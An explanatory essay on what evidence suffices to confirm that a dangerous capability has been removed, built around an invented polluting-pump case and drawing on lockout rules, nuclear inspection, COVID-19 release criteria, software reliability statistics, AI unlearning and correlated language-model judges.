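# Standards of evidence for confirming that a dangerous capability has been removed

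## What has to be confirmed after a removal

Confirming a removal means deciding whether an action meant to end a dangerous capability did so. In battle damage assessment, military analysts estimate what an air strike did to its target. After a software repair, engineers decide whether a fault that could hurt someone is gone. AI developers face the same question after unlearning, which is training meant to delete specific knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Each field needs an evidence rule, meaning a stated rule for what evidence, from which sources and at what confidence, is enough to call a removal confirmed.

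The parts of such a rule are easier to see in a small invented case.

### The pump

A chemical works pumps waste solvent from a storage tank into a stream, above the point where a town draws its water. The town has shut its intake. The local inspectorate wants the pump stopped, but the operator would rather keep it running because the tank fills up whenever the pump is idle. So the inspectorate sends in a crew with breathing gear to break the coupling that joins the motor to the pump's shaft. Contractors need three weeks to empty the tank, after which there will be no solvent left to pump.

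The town may reopen its intake once the inspectorate confirms that the pump no longer works. Under the rule, the only accepted proof is a picture from a fixed camera across the valley, showing a gap where the coupling was and a shaft that does not turn. Fog often fills the valley and can block the camera's view. The flow gauge on the outfall pipe and the crew's photographs do not count.

The crew acts, then somebody checks, and the check leads to a verdict. A good picture leads to release, and the town opens the intake. If the picture shows a turning shaft, the crew goes back in and repeats the work. If it shows only fog, the inspectorate waits and looks again. Fog is no evidence that the removal failed, though an official whose form offers only "confirmed" and "not confirmed" could easily treat it that way.

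A forced re-check is a further check made because the last one gave no result that the rule for confirming removal accepts. A scheduled re-check is made because a capability already confirmed as gone could have come back. The two look the same from the outside, since either could consist of someone pointing a camera at a pump.

Real workplaces use much the same order. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US workplace safety regulator's standard for servicing dangerous machines, requires workers to shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy source, fix a lock or warning tag to the isolating device and release any stored energy. Even if they have done all this properly, they must verify that it worked before anyone starts the repair. If hazardous energy could build up again, they must keep verifying until the work is finished or the possibility is gone.

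The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, schedules its checks by a similar logic. According to its course slides, how often it inspects a material depends on how long someone would need to turn that material into an explosive device. The goal is one month for unirradiated material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment, three months for such material once irradiated, and twelve months for material that would need more processing.

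### Four claims

"The pump is out of action" can stand for at least four claims:

1. The crew carried out the action.
2. The pump looks damaged, or at least changed.
3. The pump can no longer do its job.
4. Nobody can restore it within the period that matters.

The crew may do exactly what the order called for and still leave a pump that looks untouched, because the coupling sits under a steel guard that a tidy crew bolts back on. The first claim is then true and the second false. Even without fog, the camera will never show the picture that the inspectorate is waiting for.

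Suppose the crew uses a small explosive charge instead. It tears off the guard and blackens the casing, so the pump looks wrecked from across the valley, but the coupling is whole and the motor still drives the shaft. The pump has a lot of visible physical damage but no functional damage, which is the loss of a target's ability to do its job.

Suppose the coupling really does break and the pump moves nothing. The operator has a spare on the shelf and a fitter who can install it overnight. The recovery time, meaning the time or effort needed to restore a removed capability (US military doctrine calls it recuperation time), is one night, but the town needs three weeks. If the spare had to come from abroad and took two months, the same broken coupling would be good enough. The fourth claim therefore depends on spare parts, skilled people, somebody's wish to repair the pump, and the deadline,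 so even a sharp picture of the pump can't settle it.

The claims do not form a hierarchy in which each one guarantees those below it. The pump under its neat guard cannot do its job, yet it looks fine. A pump can also be dead without any successful action by the crew, for example if its motor burned out the night before they arrived.

The inspectorate's rule covers the second claim. It also provides some evidence for the third, since a still shaft may mean that the pump is not working, though the pump may only be between runs. The town wants to know whether the fourth claim is true.

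### Removal, suppression and safeguards

So far the crew has at least tried to end the capability. People often do something milder and describe it in the same words. A technician might reprogram the pump's controller so that the start button no longer does anything. That is suppression: the ability is still there and has stopped showing. Or the inspectorate might padlock the circuit breaker and post a guard at the gate. That is a safeguard, which leaves the capability in place and aims to prevent its harmful use. (The IAEA's "safeguards" are something else, its name for its own system of checks on nuclear material.)

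In all of these cases, the pump does not run when someone presses the start button. The cases differ in what would make it run again: a new coupling, an edit to the controller, or a key. Pressing the button cannot distinguish between them, so someone who has done only that should not report a removal.

Lockout under the OSHA standard is deliberately a safeguard that lasts only until someone takes the lock off, because the people repairing the machine want it to run afterwards. OSHA also limits which devices can isolate the energy. A disconnect switch or a line valve qualifies because it physically stops the energy, but push buttons and selector switches don't qualify, so the reprogrammed start button would fail. Warning tags are weaker than locks, and workers who rely on them must learn that tags provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security".

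The distinction is harder to maintain with AI models, partly because "unlearning" refers to both sides of it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. The most thorough removal it describes is to delete the unwanted documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This guarantees that those documents had no influence on the new model, but not that the model lacks the ability, because models generalize beyond their training data. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman and still get a model that draws something very like him. Someone can delete a single paper on designing new viruses, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern spread over many documents, with no one file to delete. In the pump's terms,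 the first claim can be true beyond doubt while the third remains unconfirmed.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods for large language models, presents suppression as more pragmatic than true removal, because removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is difficult at scale and may make the model less useful. Suppression methods can act on the user's input, the model's internal states or its raw output scores, and they do not try to eliminate the traces of what the model learned. According to the survey, full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee in any case, which bears directly on the fourth claim.

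The border between suppression and safeguards is loose. Bogen and colleagues count an output filter that a company puts around a model as suppression, and if the filter's purpose is to stop misuse, it is also a safeguard. The border between suppression and removal matters more for confirmation. Once someone admits that the capability is still there, evaluators need to test how well access to it is blocked, against whom, and who can unlock it.

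### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If the pump pushes solvent into the stream even once, that is enough to show that the removal has failed. If somebody presses the start button and nothing happens, that is much weaker evidence that the removal worked, because the breaker may have tripped, the tank may be empty, or they may have pressed the wrong button.

Trying the start button is still worth doing. OSHAcademy, a training provider, teaches workers to attempt a restart as part of verification, and notes that some companies call their whole program "Lock, Tag, Try". But a machine that will not start can still burn someone, and OSHAcademy says the worker should also test, as necessary, whether components have discharged, heat has dissipated and pressure has dropped.

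A failed demonstration is good evidence of removal only if the test would have succeeded had the ability been there. If an identical pump with an intact coupling stands next door at the works, the inspectorate can check this fairly easily by running the same start procedure on it. The first pump's failure to start counts as evidence only if the twin starts. A language model is harder to check because the number of ways to ask is practically unlimited, and a tester who gets no dangerous answer may have asked badly. Bogen and colleagues call it a mistake to think that a limited set of changes to a model's parameters can support guarantees about what it could or could not produce.

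A demonstration of the capability itself refutes a claim of removal, but a mere sign of the capability may not. For example, liquid running back down a pipe can turn a pump's shaft with the motor disconnected, and on camera the pump appears to work. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they wipe surfaces with ultraclean cloth and have laboratories search the cloth for nuclear material, because they can bring in traces on their own clothing. The IAEA therefore provides for swiping the team's hands and clothing before they enter a site, as a check on contamination. In its safeguards glossary, the agency also says that an anomaly in seals or camera records does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and that the final answer comes from verifying the material itself.

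### Two errors and a delay

The inspectorate can make two kinds of error. One is a false confirmation, where it declares the capability removed when it is still there, and the town then drinks solvent. The other is a needless repeat, where it orders a second removal after the first had worked and sends people back into the fumes to break a coupling that is already broken. With the same evidence, guarding more strictly against one error generally means making more of the other, so the level of confidence to require depends on how much harm each would do.

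Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it usually takes time to gather, and delay is a third source of harm. Suppose fog hides the pump for a week. If the removal failed, solvent flows all week past the closed intake to whoever uses the stream lower down. If it worked, the town's hospital spends the week relying on water from tanker trucks unnecessarily. The inspectorate can't tell which is happening. Waiting until it is sure protects only against false confirmation.

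Waiting also makes the evidence less reliable. If the operator has a spare coupling, even a perfect picture from Monday is weaker evidence by Friday, because the operator could have installed the spare since then.

Sometimes delay does little harm. If the town has a second reservoir and the crew has padlocked the breaker, a week of fog is mostly a nuisance. The padlock is a temporary safeguard while the removal is still unconfirmed. Similarly, IAEA inspectors can use seals and surveillance to "freeze" nuclear material they have not yet verified until they can measure it. An interim measure has to hold, so it also needs checking.

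### Which sources count

Part of the town's trouble comes from the camera clause, which is a designated-source rule, meaning that only one named kind of source can provide confirmation. Under an any-source rule, one adequate source of any accepted kind can provide it, so the flow gauge might be enough on a foggy day. Under a corroboration rule, two or more separate sources must agree, such as the camera and the gauge.

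The word "separate" is important in that last definition because two pieces of evidence can be wrong for the same reason. Fog that blocks one camera's view also blocks the view of another on the same mast. The crew's photographs and written report come from the same people, who may have broken the coupling on the wrong pump and documented that work thoroughly.

The same set of instruments can serve different rules. Where nuclear material is difficult to verify, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures to raise confidence in the results and reduce the need to verify again. The two measures could serve a corroboration rule, if both have to agree, or an any-source rule, if either is enough when the other fails. A rule can also specify who must verify without specifying the instrument. OSHA makes the authorized employee responsible for verifying isolation and leaves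 the tests to be specified in the employer's own procedure.

The phrase "single-source requirement" is ambiguous. Some people use it to mean that any one source is enough (the any-source rule), but strictly it means that only one particular source counts (the designated-source rule). Suppose the flow gauge reads zero on a day when fog prevents the designated check. Under the any-source rule, the inspectorate can confirm the removal and the town can open its intake. Under the designated-source rule, the gauge reading doesn't count, and they have to wait for the fog to clear. The any-source rule is quicker, but here the confirmation is only as reliable as the gauge, which also reads zero when the tank is empty or the operator has closed a valve for the afternoon.

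## How much evidence is enough, and what waiting costs

Whichever sources the inspectorate accepts, it still has to decide how sure it must be that the pump is dead before the town opens its intake. Nobody can be certain of that from across a valley, so the required confidence has to be below 100 percent. The inspectorate can calculate it by comparing the harm of opening too early with the harm of waiting too long.

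### Setting the threshold

Call the cost of a false confirmation L, the cost of a needless repeat R, and the probability that the pump still works s. If the inspectorate declares the pump dead, it pays L with probability s, so the expected cost is sL. If it sends the crew back, it pays R only when the first job had already worked, so the expected cost is (1 − s)R. (A repeat that turns out to be necessary counts as free, since somebody would have had to do it anyway. The sum also assumes that the repeat succeeds.) Declaring the pump dead is the cheaper choice when

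sL < (1 − s)R, which rearranges to s < R/(R + L).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the inspectorate should go with whichever conclusion is more likely. If a false confirmation is 19 times as bad as a needless repeat (L is 19 times R), the threshold is 1/20, so the inspectorate should confirm once it is more than 95 percent sure. The US military also uses a 95 percent standard for one of its categories of damage. Someone who chooses 95 percent out of habit is also choosing the 19-to-1 ratio, whether or not they would defend it.

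For the town, an L of 19 times R is probably too low, since solvent in the drinking water is far worse than one more unpleasant morning for the crew. If L is 999 times R, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. Suppose the chance that the pump still works is 2 percent. The expected loss is then about 20R from declaring it dead now and 0.98R from sending the crew back. The crew should go, even though 98 out of 100 such trips will be needless. Many needless repeats are therefore only weak evidence that the rule was too strict, because a good rule produces many of them when L is much larger than R.

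R can also be large, for example when a second visit could kill a member of the crew. The ratio is then smaller, and the inspectorate should accept less certainty.

### What a clear result is worth

The inspectorate needs an estimate of s to use the threshold. Suppose crews doing this kind of job leave one pump in five working, so s starts at 20 percent. Suppose also that the check misses a working pump 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the pump is between runs, and never reports a disabled pump as working.

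Of 1,000 such pumps, 200 still work, and the check wrongly clears 60 of them. It also clears all 800 dead ones, so 60 of the 860 cleared pumps still work, or about 7.0 percent. A second, independent check clears 18 of those 60 and all 800 dead pumps again, leaving 18 working pumps among 818 cleared, or about 2.2 percent. The 5 percent threshold requires two clear results, and the 0.1 percent threshold requires five.

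The second check helps this much only if its misses are unrelated to the first one's. If the same cause makes both miss a working pump, the figure stays at 7.0 percent however many times the inspectorate repeats the check. The figure also depends on the starting estimate. If crews had left half of all pumps working, two clear results would leave the figure at 8.3 percent, and the inspectorate would need a third.

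It is easy to assume that a test gives no false positives, and doing so can lead to serious errors. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, gives the example of a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test for it that has given no false positives in 13,000 tries. If the false-positive rate is really zero, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it is one in 13,000, only 4.9 percent of them do.

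The pump is a less extreme case because working pumps are not as rare. If the check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, say from liquid running back and turning the shaft, a clear result is almost as strong as before, with 7.3 percent of cleared pumps still working. An alarm is much weaker evidence than before, especially if it comes late. After two clear results, an alarm leaves only about a 26 percent chance that the pump works. That is still well above 5 percent, so the crew goes back, but most of those trips will be needless.

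### What a run of clean tests proves

The pump calculation relied on a known miss rate. After a software repair, engineers seldom know how often a remaining fault would cause a test to fail. They usually know only that they ran n tests and saw no failures.

Let p be the unknown chance of failure on each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only 5 percent of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, sets it out this way:

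(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. With 30 clean tests, the bound is about 10 percent (9.5 percent without the approximation), and with 300 it is about 1 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who claim zero deaths in a series of operations, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies also use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials.

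The 3/n bound holds only if the tests catch every failure that occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly it checked for adverse effects. If the tests detect only 70 percent of the failures that occur, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.7n), or about 4.3/n.

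Two further assumptions matter more. One is that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody then knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Three hundred failure-free tests on easy inputs therefore put a 1 percent ceiling on the failure rate only for easy inputs.

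The other assumption is that the tests are independent. If one success makes the next nearly certain, because the machine is already warm or the inputs hardly change, a thousand clean runs may provide little more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives a stranger result: if an assessor allows for such correlation and has only weak evidence from before the tests, a long clean run can lower the confidence they can justify. Roughly speaking, mediocre software whose successes come in long clusters would also produce an unbroken streak, and a cautious assessor has no grounds for ruling that out. The paper recommends gathering enough other evidence before testing starts.

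The bound of 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and using it as the probability of failure in the R/(R + L) calculation can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a repaired program will run once more, and a failure would be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary second repair. A second repair is then justified only if the chance of failure is above 5 percent. After 30 clean tests the bound is about 10 percent, so someone who treats it as the chance of failure will order the repair. But an engineer who started out regarding every failure rate as equally likely would now put the chance of failure on the next run at 1 in 32, about 3 percent, and let the program run. L already accounts for how bad a failure would be, so inflating the probability counts the same caution twice. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire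 in this way and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

### Failure rates too low to test for

The rule of three works for hours of operation as well as for separate tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours requires running it for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one unit.

Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours for civil aircraft systems. They think this limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

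In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot confirm very low failure rates. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure is ten billion hours, which is more than a million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

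The usual methods for reducing the amount of testing have problems of their own. One is to find and fix bugs, fit a curve to the improvement, and extrapolate. For one program in an earlier experiment, the curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version errs once in a million runs and the errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be as high as about 1 in 100, and showing that the versions are independent takes as much testing as the voting was meant to save.

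Speeding up the tests helps only with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than normal use. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer was right.

Testing need not supply all the evidence. An engineer who holds the two halves of a broken coupling doesn't need 3,000 failed starts to know that the motor can't turn the shaft. Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable products exist, including some with complex software. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The question is how much of that reliability anyone had good reason to expect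 beforehand.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that if a system runs for t hours without failure, an observer who started from complete ignorance can give it only an even chance of running for another t hours. If observers can test for only a thousand hours but want an even chance of a million, they have to believe in the million more or less from the start. A good record for the development method supports some of that belief, but even if all ten earlier products met the target, the estimated chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, though Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the improvement to be dramatic.

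Prior evidence also changes how many failure-free tests a modest claim requires. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers the claim that software has a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who makes only a few broad assumptions about the failure rate, and assumes the worst about everything else, needs between 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 for the first assessor and at least 52,000 for the second.

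Under some assumptions, no finite number of clean runs can restore the confidence lost after a single failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. If the monitor makes one error of a known kind, and the assessor has no evidence of a minimum rate for that kind of error in good monitors, the most cautious reading is that good monitors practically never make it. On that reading, this monitor is not a good one, however many clean runs follow. If there is evidence that even good monitors occasionally make each kind of error, a finite number of clean runs can restore confidence.

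Running many units side by side shortens the wait. Ten thousand units cut it from 342,000 years to 34, and a product with a million copies in use would need about four months. But that evidence mostly arrives after release, when a failure already hurts someone. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes recent work on releasing self-driving cars in stages, so that few people are exposed early on and each stage without a failure supports a somewhat larger claim about the next. The paper also summarizes work that carries over evidence from earlier versions of the software, provided there is reason to think the change was an improvement.

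Butler and Finelli's argument holds for claims of a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Testing can contribute very little to such claims, so anyone who makes one is relying on the design. Testing is more useful for less demanding targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 similarly recommends statistical testing but accepts that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way. If a removal only needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, confirming it takes 3,000 tests without a failure, which is tedious but possible.

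### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

So far the number of tests has been fixed in advance. That wastes time if the answer becomes obvious early. But a tester who stops the first time the results look good will make more errors than planned, because each check is another chance for the results to look good by luck.

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) worked out a way to stop early without that penalty. In his method, now called the sequential probability ratio test, the tester names two failure rates to tell apart, chooses an acceptable risk for each kind of error, and keeps a running score of how much better the results fit one rate than the other.

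Suppose a good repair leaves a failure rate of 1 percent, a bad one leaves 10 percent, and the tester tolerates a 5 percent risk of accepting a bad repair and a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good one. The tester keeps a score, starting at 1, that rises with evidence that the repair is bad. A clean trial has a 90 percent chance if the repair is bad and a 99 percent chance if it is good, so each clean trial multiplies the score by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11. A failure is ten times as likely if the repair is bad, so each failure multiplies the score by 10. The tester accepts the repair when the score falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and rejects it when the score reaches 19.

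A repair passes after 31 clean trials in a row, when the score first falls below 1/19. A repair with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 73 percent chance of passing at that point, compared with about 4 percent for one with a rate of 10 percent. One failure raises the number of clean trials required from 31 to 56, and a repair that fails twice within the first 19 trials is rejected. A plan with a fixed number of trials would need 61 to keep both risks under 5 percent.

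The saving extends beyond this example. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that of all tests with the same error risks, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Testing can take much longer when a repair's true rate falls between the two hypothesized rates. In the example, the score has no average drift up or down when the true rate is near 4 percent, so in practice the tester needs a cap on the number of trials.

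The two risks need not be equal. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald lets the investigator choose what risks of a wrong decision to tolerate. To lower the risk of accepting a bad repair from 5 percent to 0.1 percent while leaving the other at 5 percent, the tester needs a clean run of 72 trials. If trials are quick and independent, this is a fairly easy way to make the risk of false confirmation fifty times smaller.

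### Whether to check once more

Wald's test counts trials without accounting for how long each one takes, which may be a second or a week. When trials are slow, the inspectorate also has to decide whether the next one is worth waiting for. Another trial is worth running only if at least one possible result would change the decision, and if deciding better is expected to prevent more loss than the delay causes.

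In the pump example, suppose L is 19 times R and the check gives no false alarms. After one clear result, the chance that the pump still works is 7.0 percent. This is above the threshold, so without more evidence the inspectorate should send the crew back, at an expected cost of 0.93R. If it checks again first, the result will probably be clear, which lowers the chance to 2.2 percent and lets the inspectorate confirm the removal. If the shaft turns, the pump still works and the crew is needed. The extra check reduces the expected cost to about 0.40R, a saving of 0.53R, so it is worth making if the delay costs less than that.

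The same calculation at each stage gives:

| Clear results so far | Chance the pump still works | Best decision now | Most that one further check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Repeat | 0 |
| 1 | 7.0% | Repeat | 0.53R |
| 2 | 2.2% | Confirm | 0.29R |
| 3 | 0.7% | Confirm | 0.09R |
| 4 | 0.2% | Confirm | 0.03R |

The value in the first row is zero because, starting from 20 percent, the inspectorate will send the crew back whether or not the first check is clear. That check is therefore worth nothing on its own, but planning for two checks, with the second made only if the first is clear, saves 0.46R in total. An official who considers only one check at a time would never make the first.

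From the third row on, the value falls quickly because only an alarm could change the decision, and alarms are becoming unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in debugging as well. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the program's current average time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

A very large L does not always favor more checking. If L is 999 times R and the inspectorate has two clear results, it would need three more before it could confirm. The chance of getting them is worth only about 0.38R in total, so unless the checks are quick and cheap, the inspectorate should stop checking and send the crew back.

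Fog makes a further check more expensive because the inspectorate has to wait longer for a usable picture. Suppose each day of delay costs 0.1R and the inspectorate already has one clear result. If the camera can see the pump one day in four, the next usable picture takes four days on average. That wait costs 0.4R, so the check is just worth making if it saves 0.53R. If the camera can see the pump only one day in ten, the average wait costs R, and it would be cheaper to break the coupling again.

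## Which sources count, and when the rule forces repeated checks

Fog delays the inspectorate only because its rule allows no evidence except the camera's. To estimate the delay, suppose the crew really has broken the coupling, the camera gives a usable view on 40 percent of days, and each day's weather is independent of the others. The inspectorate checks the camera once a day until it has the evidence the rule requires.

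### How long each rule takes

If each look has a chance q of giving a usable view, a job takes 1/q looks on average. Here q is 0.4, so the average is 2.5 looks, which means the designated-source rule forces an average of 1.5 re-checks per job. The chance of three days in a row without a usable view is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent, so about one job in five is still open after three days.

A vibration sensor bolted to the pump's housing would add a second source, since it would detect a turning shaft. Machinery at a nearby mill would drown out its signal on half of all days, regardless of the weather. Under an any-source rule, the inspectorate would have to wait only when both sources fail on the same day, which would happen 30 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5). The average wait would fall to 1/0.7, or about 1.4 days.

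A corroboration rule is slower. If both sources must report on the same day, the daily chance is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, and the average wait is 5 days. If the inspectorate may combine a picture from Monday with a sensor reading from Thursday, it waits until the slower source has reported. The waits for the earlier and later reports add up to the two sources' separate waits, which average 2.5 and 2 days. Subtracting the average wait for the earlier report, 1.4 days, leaves about 3.1 days.

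| Rule | Average days to a verdict | Forced re-checks per job | Still open after three days | Still open after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or sensor (any source) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.7% | 0.02% |
| Camera only (designated source) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Both, on any days (corroboration) | 3.1 | 2.1 | 31.4% | 3.6% |
| Both, on the same day (corroboration) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 51.2% | 21.0% |

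The camera-only figures are optimistic because real fog comes in spells. If 80 percent of foggy days are followed by another foggy day, and 40 percent of all days are still clear, the average wait rises to 4 days and 38 percent of jobs are still open after three. The sensor is more useful in such weather because it fails for a different reason than the camera does.

The steel guard blocks the camera's view permanently, so if crews bolt it back on in even one job in ten, the average wait under the camera-only rule is infinite. Under the any-source rule, those jobs take two days on average, because the sensor still works.

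### What forces a re-check

A designated-source rule forces many re-checks when, and only when, its source often gives no usable result and the rule allows no substitute. If the camera worked on 95 days out of 100, the same rule would force about one re-check for every 19 jobs, and hardly anyone would complain.

Companies that take card payments online follow a rule of this milder kind. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) explains that they must show passing security scans from a vendor on the council's approved list. A scan counts only if the vendor used its approved scanning tool. Companies can choose any vendor on the list, and a website is normally available to be scanned, so missing results should be rare. Companies do repeat scans after failing one, but only because the scan found something to fix.

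Access to the source may also depend on someone who gains by blocking it. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors away from its near-bomb-grade uranium for more than a year, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and the agency cannot make up for that by waiting.

A source can be available and working properly yet fail to give the result a rule requires, because it measures something other than the capability. In January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that recovered COVID-19 patients should stay in isolation until they had two negative PCR tests at least 24 hours apart. PCR detects the virus's genetic material, which can remain for weeks after a patient has stopped being infectious. WHO's *Criteria for releasing COVID-19 patients from isolation* (2020) describes the results: long isolation for people who were probably no longer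 infectious, test shortages in many countries, and patients whose results changed from negative back to positive. Requiring two negatives in a row makes the delay much longer. If a recovered patient tests negative half the time, at random, getting two consecutive negatives takes six tests on average.

In May 2020 WHO replaced the tests with a waiting period of at least ten days from the first symptoms, plus at least three days without symptoms. In a study of 129 severely or critically ill patients, the chance of growing live virus from a sample fell below 5 percent about 15 days after symptoms began. The patients who still carried live virus still had symptoms, so the new rule would have kept them in isolation. WHO accepted that a small risk remained, and said that laboratory tests could still be useful where even a small risk was too much. Singapore's Ministry of Health similarly dropped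 the exit tests for most people in its *Revised discharge criteria for Covid-19 patients*, but kept the two negative tests for patients with weakened immune systems, who can shed live virus for longer.

Forced re-checks add no assurance. In the earlier Bayesian example, one clear picture leaves a 7.0 percent chance that the pump still works, whether that picture came on the first day or on the tenth, after nine foggy ones. Foggy pictures do harm if someone reads them as failures. If 60 percent of days are foggy and four in five jobs succeed, an official who sends the crew back after every foggy picture will order a needless repeat in 48 percent of jobs on the first day alone.

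### What a second source adds

Accepting the sensor's readings saves time but also means accepting its errors. Suppose the sensor misses a working pump half the time, compared with 30 percent for the camera, and neither ever gives a false alarm. As before, crews leave 200 pumps in every 1,000 still working. After a clear reading from the sensor alone, there is still an 11.1 percent chance that the pump works. Under the any-source rule, three in seven verdicts rest on the sensor alone.

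The any-source rule also needs a provision for days when the two sources disagree. Under a literal reading, one clear result is enough, even if the other source shows a turning shaft.

| Rule | Working pumps wrongly cleared, out of 200 | Chance that a cleared pump still works |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 60 | 7.0% |
| Either source, any clear result is enough | 97 | 10.8% |
| Either source, but an alarm overrules a clear result | 69 | 7.9% |
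| Both sources, independent misses | 30 | 3.6% |
| Both sources, fully shared blind spot | 60 | 7.0% |

Of the 37 extra false confirmations under the any-source rule, 28 occur because the rule, read literally, accepts a clear result even when another source raises an alarm. Letting the alarm overrule the clear result prevents these 28 and, in this example, blocks no correct confirmations because there are no false alarms.

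The corroboration rule halves the number of false confirmations if the two sources miss for unrelated reasons. Engineers who write safety arguments hope for a similar benefit when they support one claim with two lines of argument. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* compares this to a system with a backup, which people expect to be more reliable than either of its parts.

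But a working pump neither turns nor vibrates between runs, so the camera and the sensor both miss it during an idle hour. If the sensor misses every working pump that the camera misses, the second clear result removes none of the 60 errors. The same-day version of the rule is the slowest of the four and also the most prone to this problem, because both readings can fall in the same idle hour. Readings from different days are more likely to include a time when the pump is running, although the operator then has time to change something in between. Pressing the start button before each reading would be better still.

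### Shared blind spots

Most of the evidence suggests that separate sources don't make independent mistakes, though people have often assumed they do. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption, which is the basis for taking a vote among several versions of a program. According to the engineering blogger Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, though only for the problem they had set. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they work from the same specification or all find the same step hard.

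The same thing happens when AI developers use language models as judges of other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked a panel of ten judges which of two answers was better, on 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. They converted the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.206, ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help for long, because at that correlation the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.9.

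The more accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Combining their votes raised accuracy from an average of 92 percent to just over 93. If the errors of two camera checks were equally correlated, two clear pictures would leave a 4.9 percent chance that the pump works, instead of 2.2 percent.

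*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows that agreement among judges can hide shared errors. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas fewer than one such unanimous error would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

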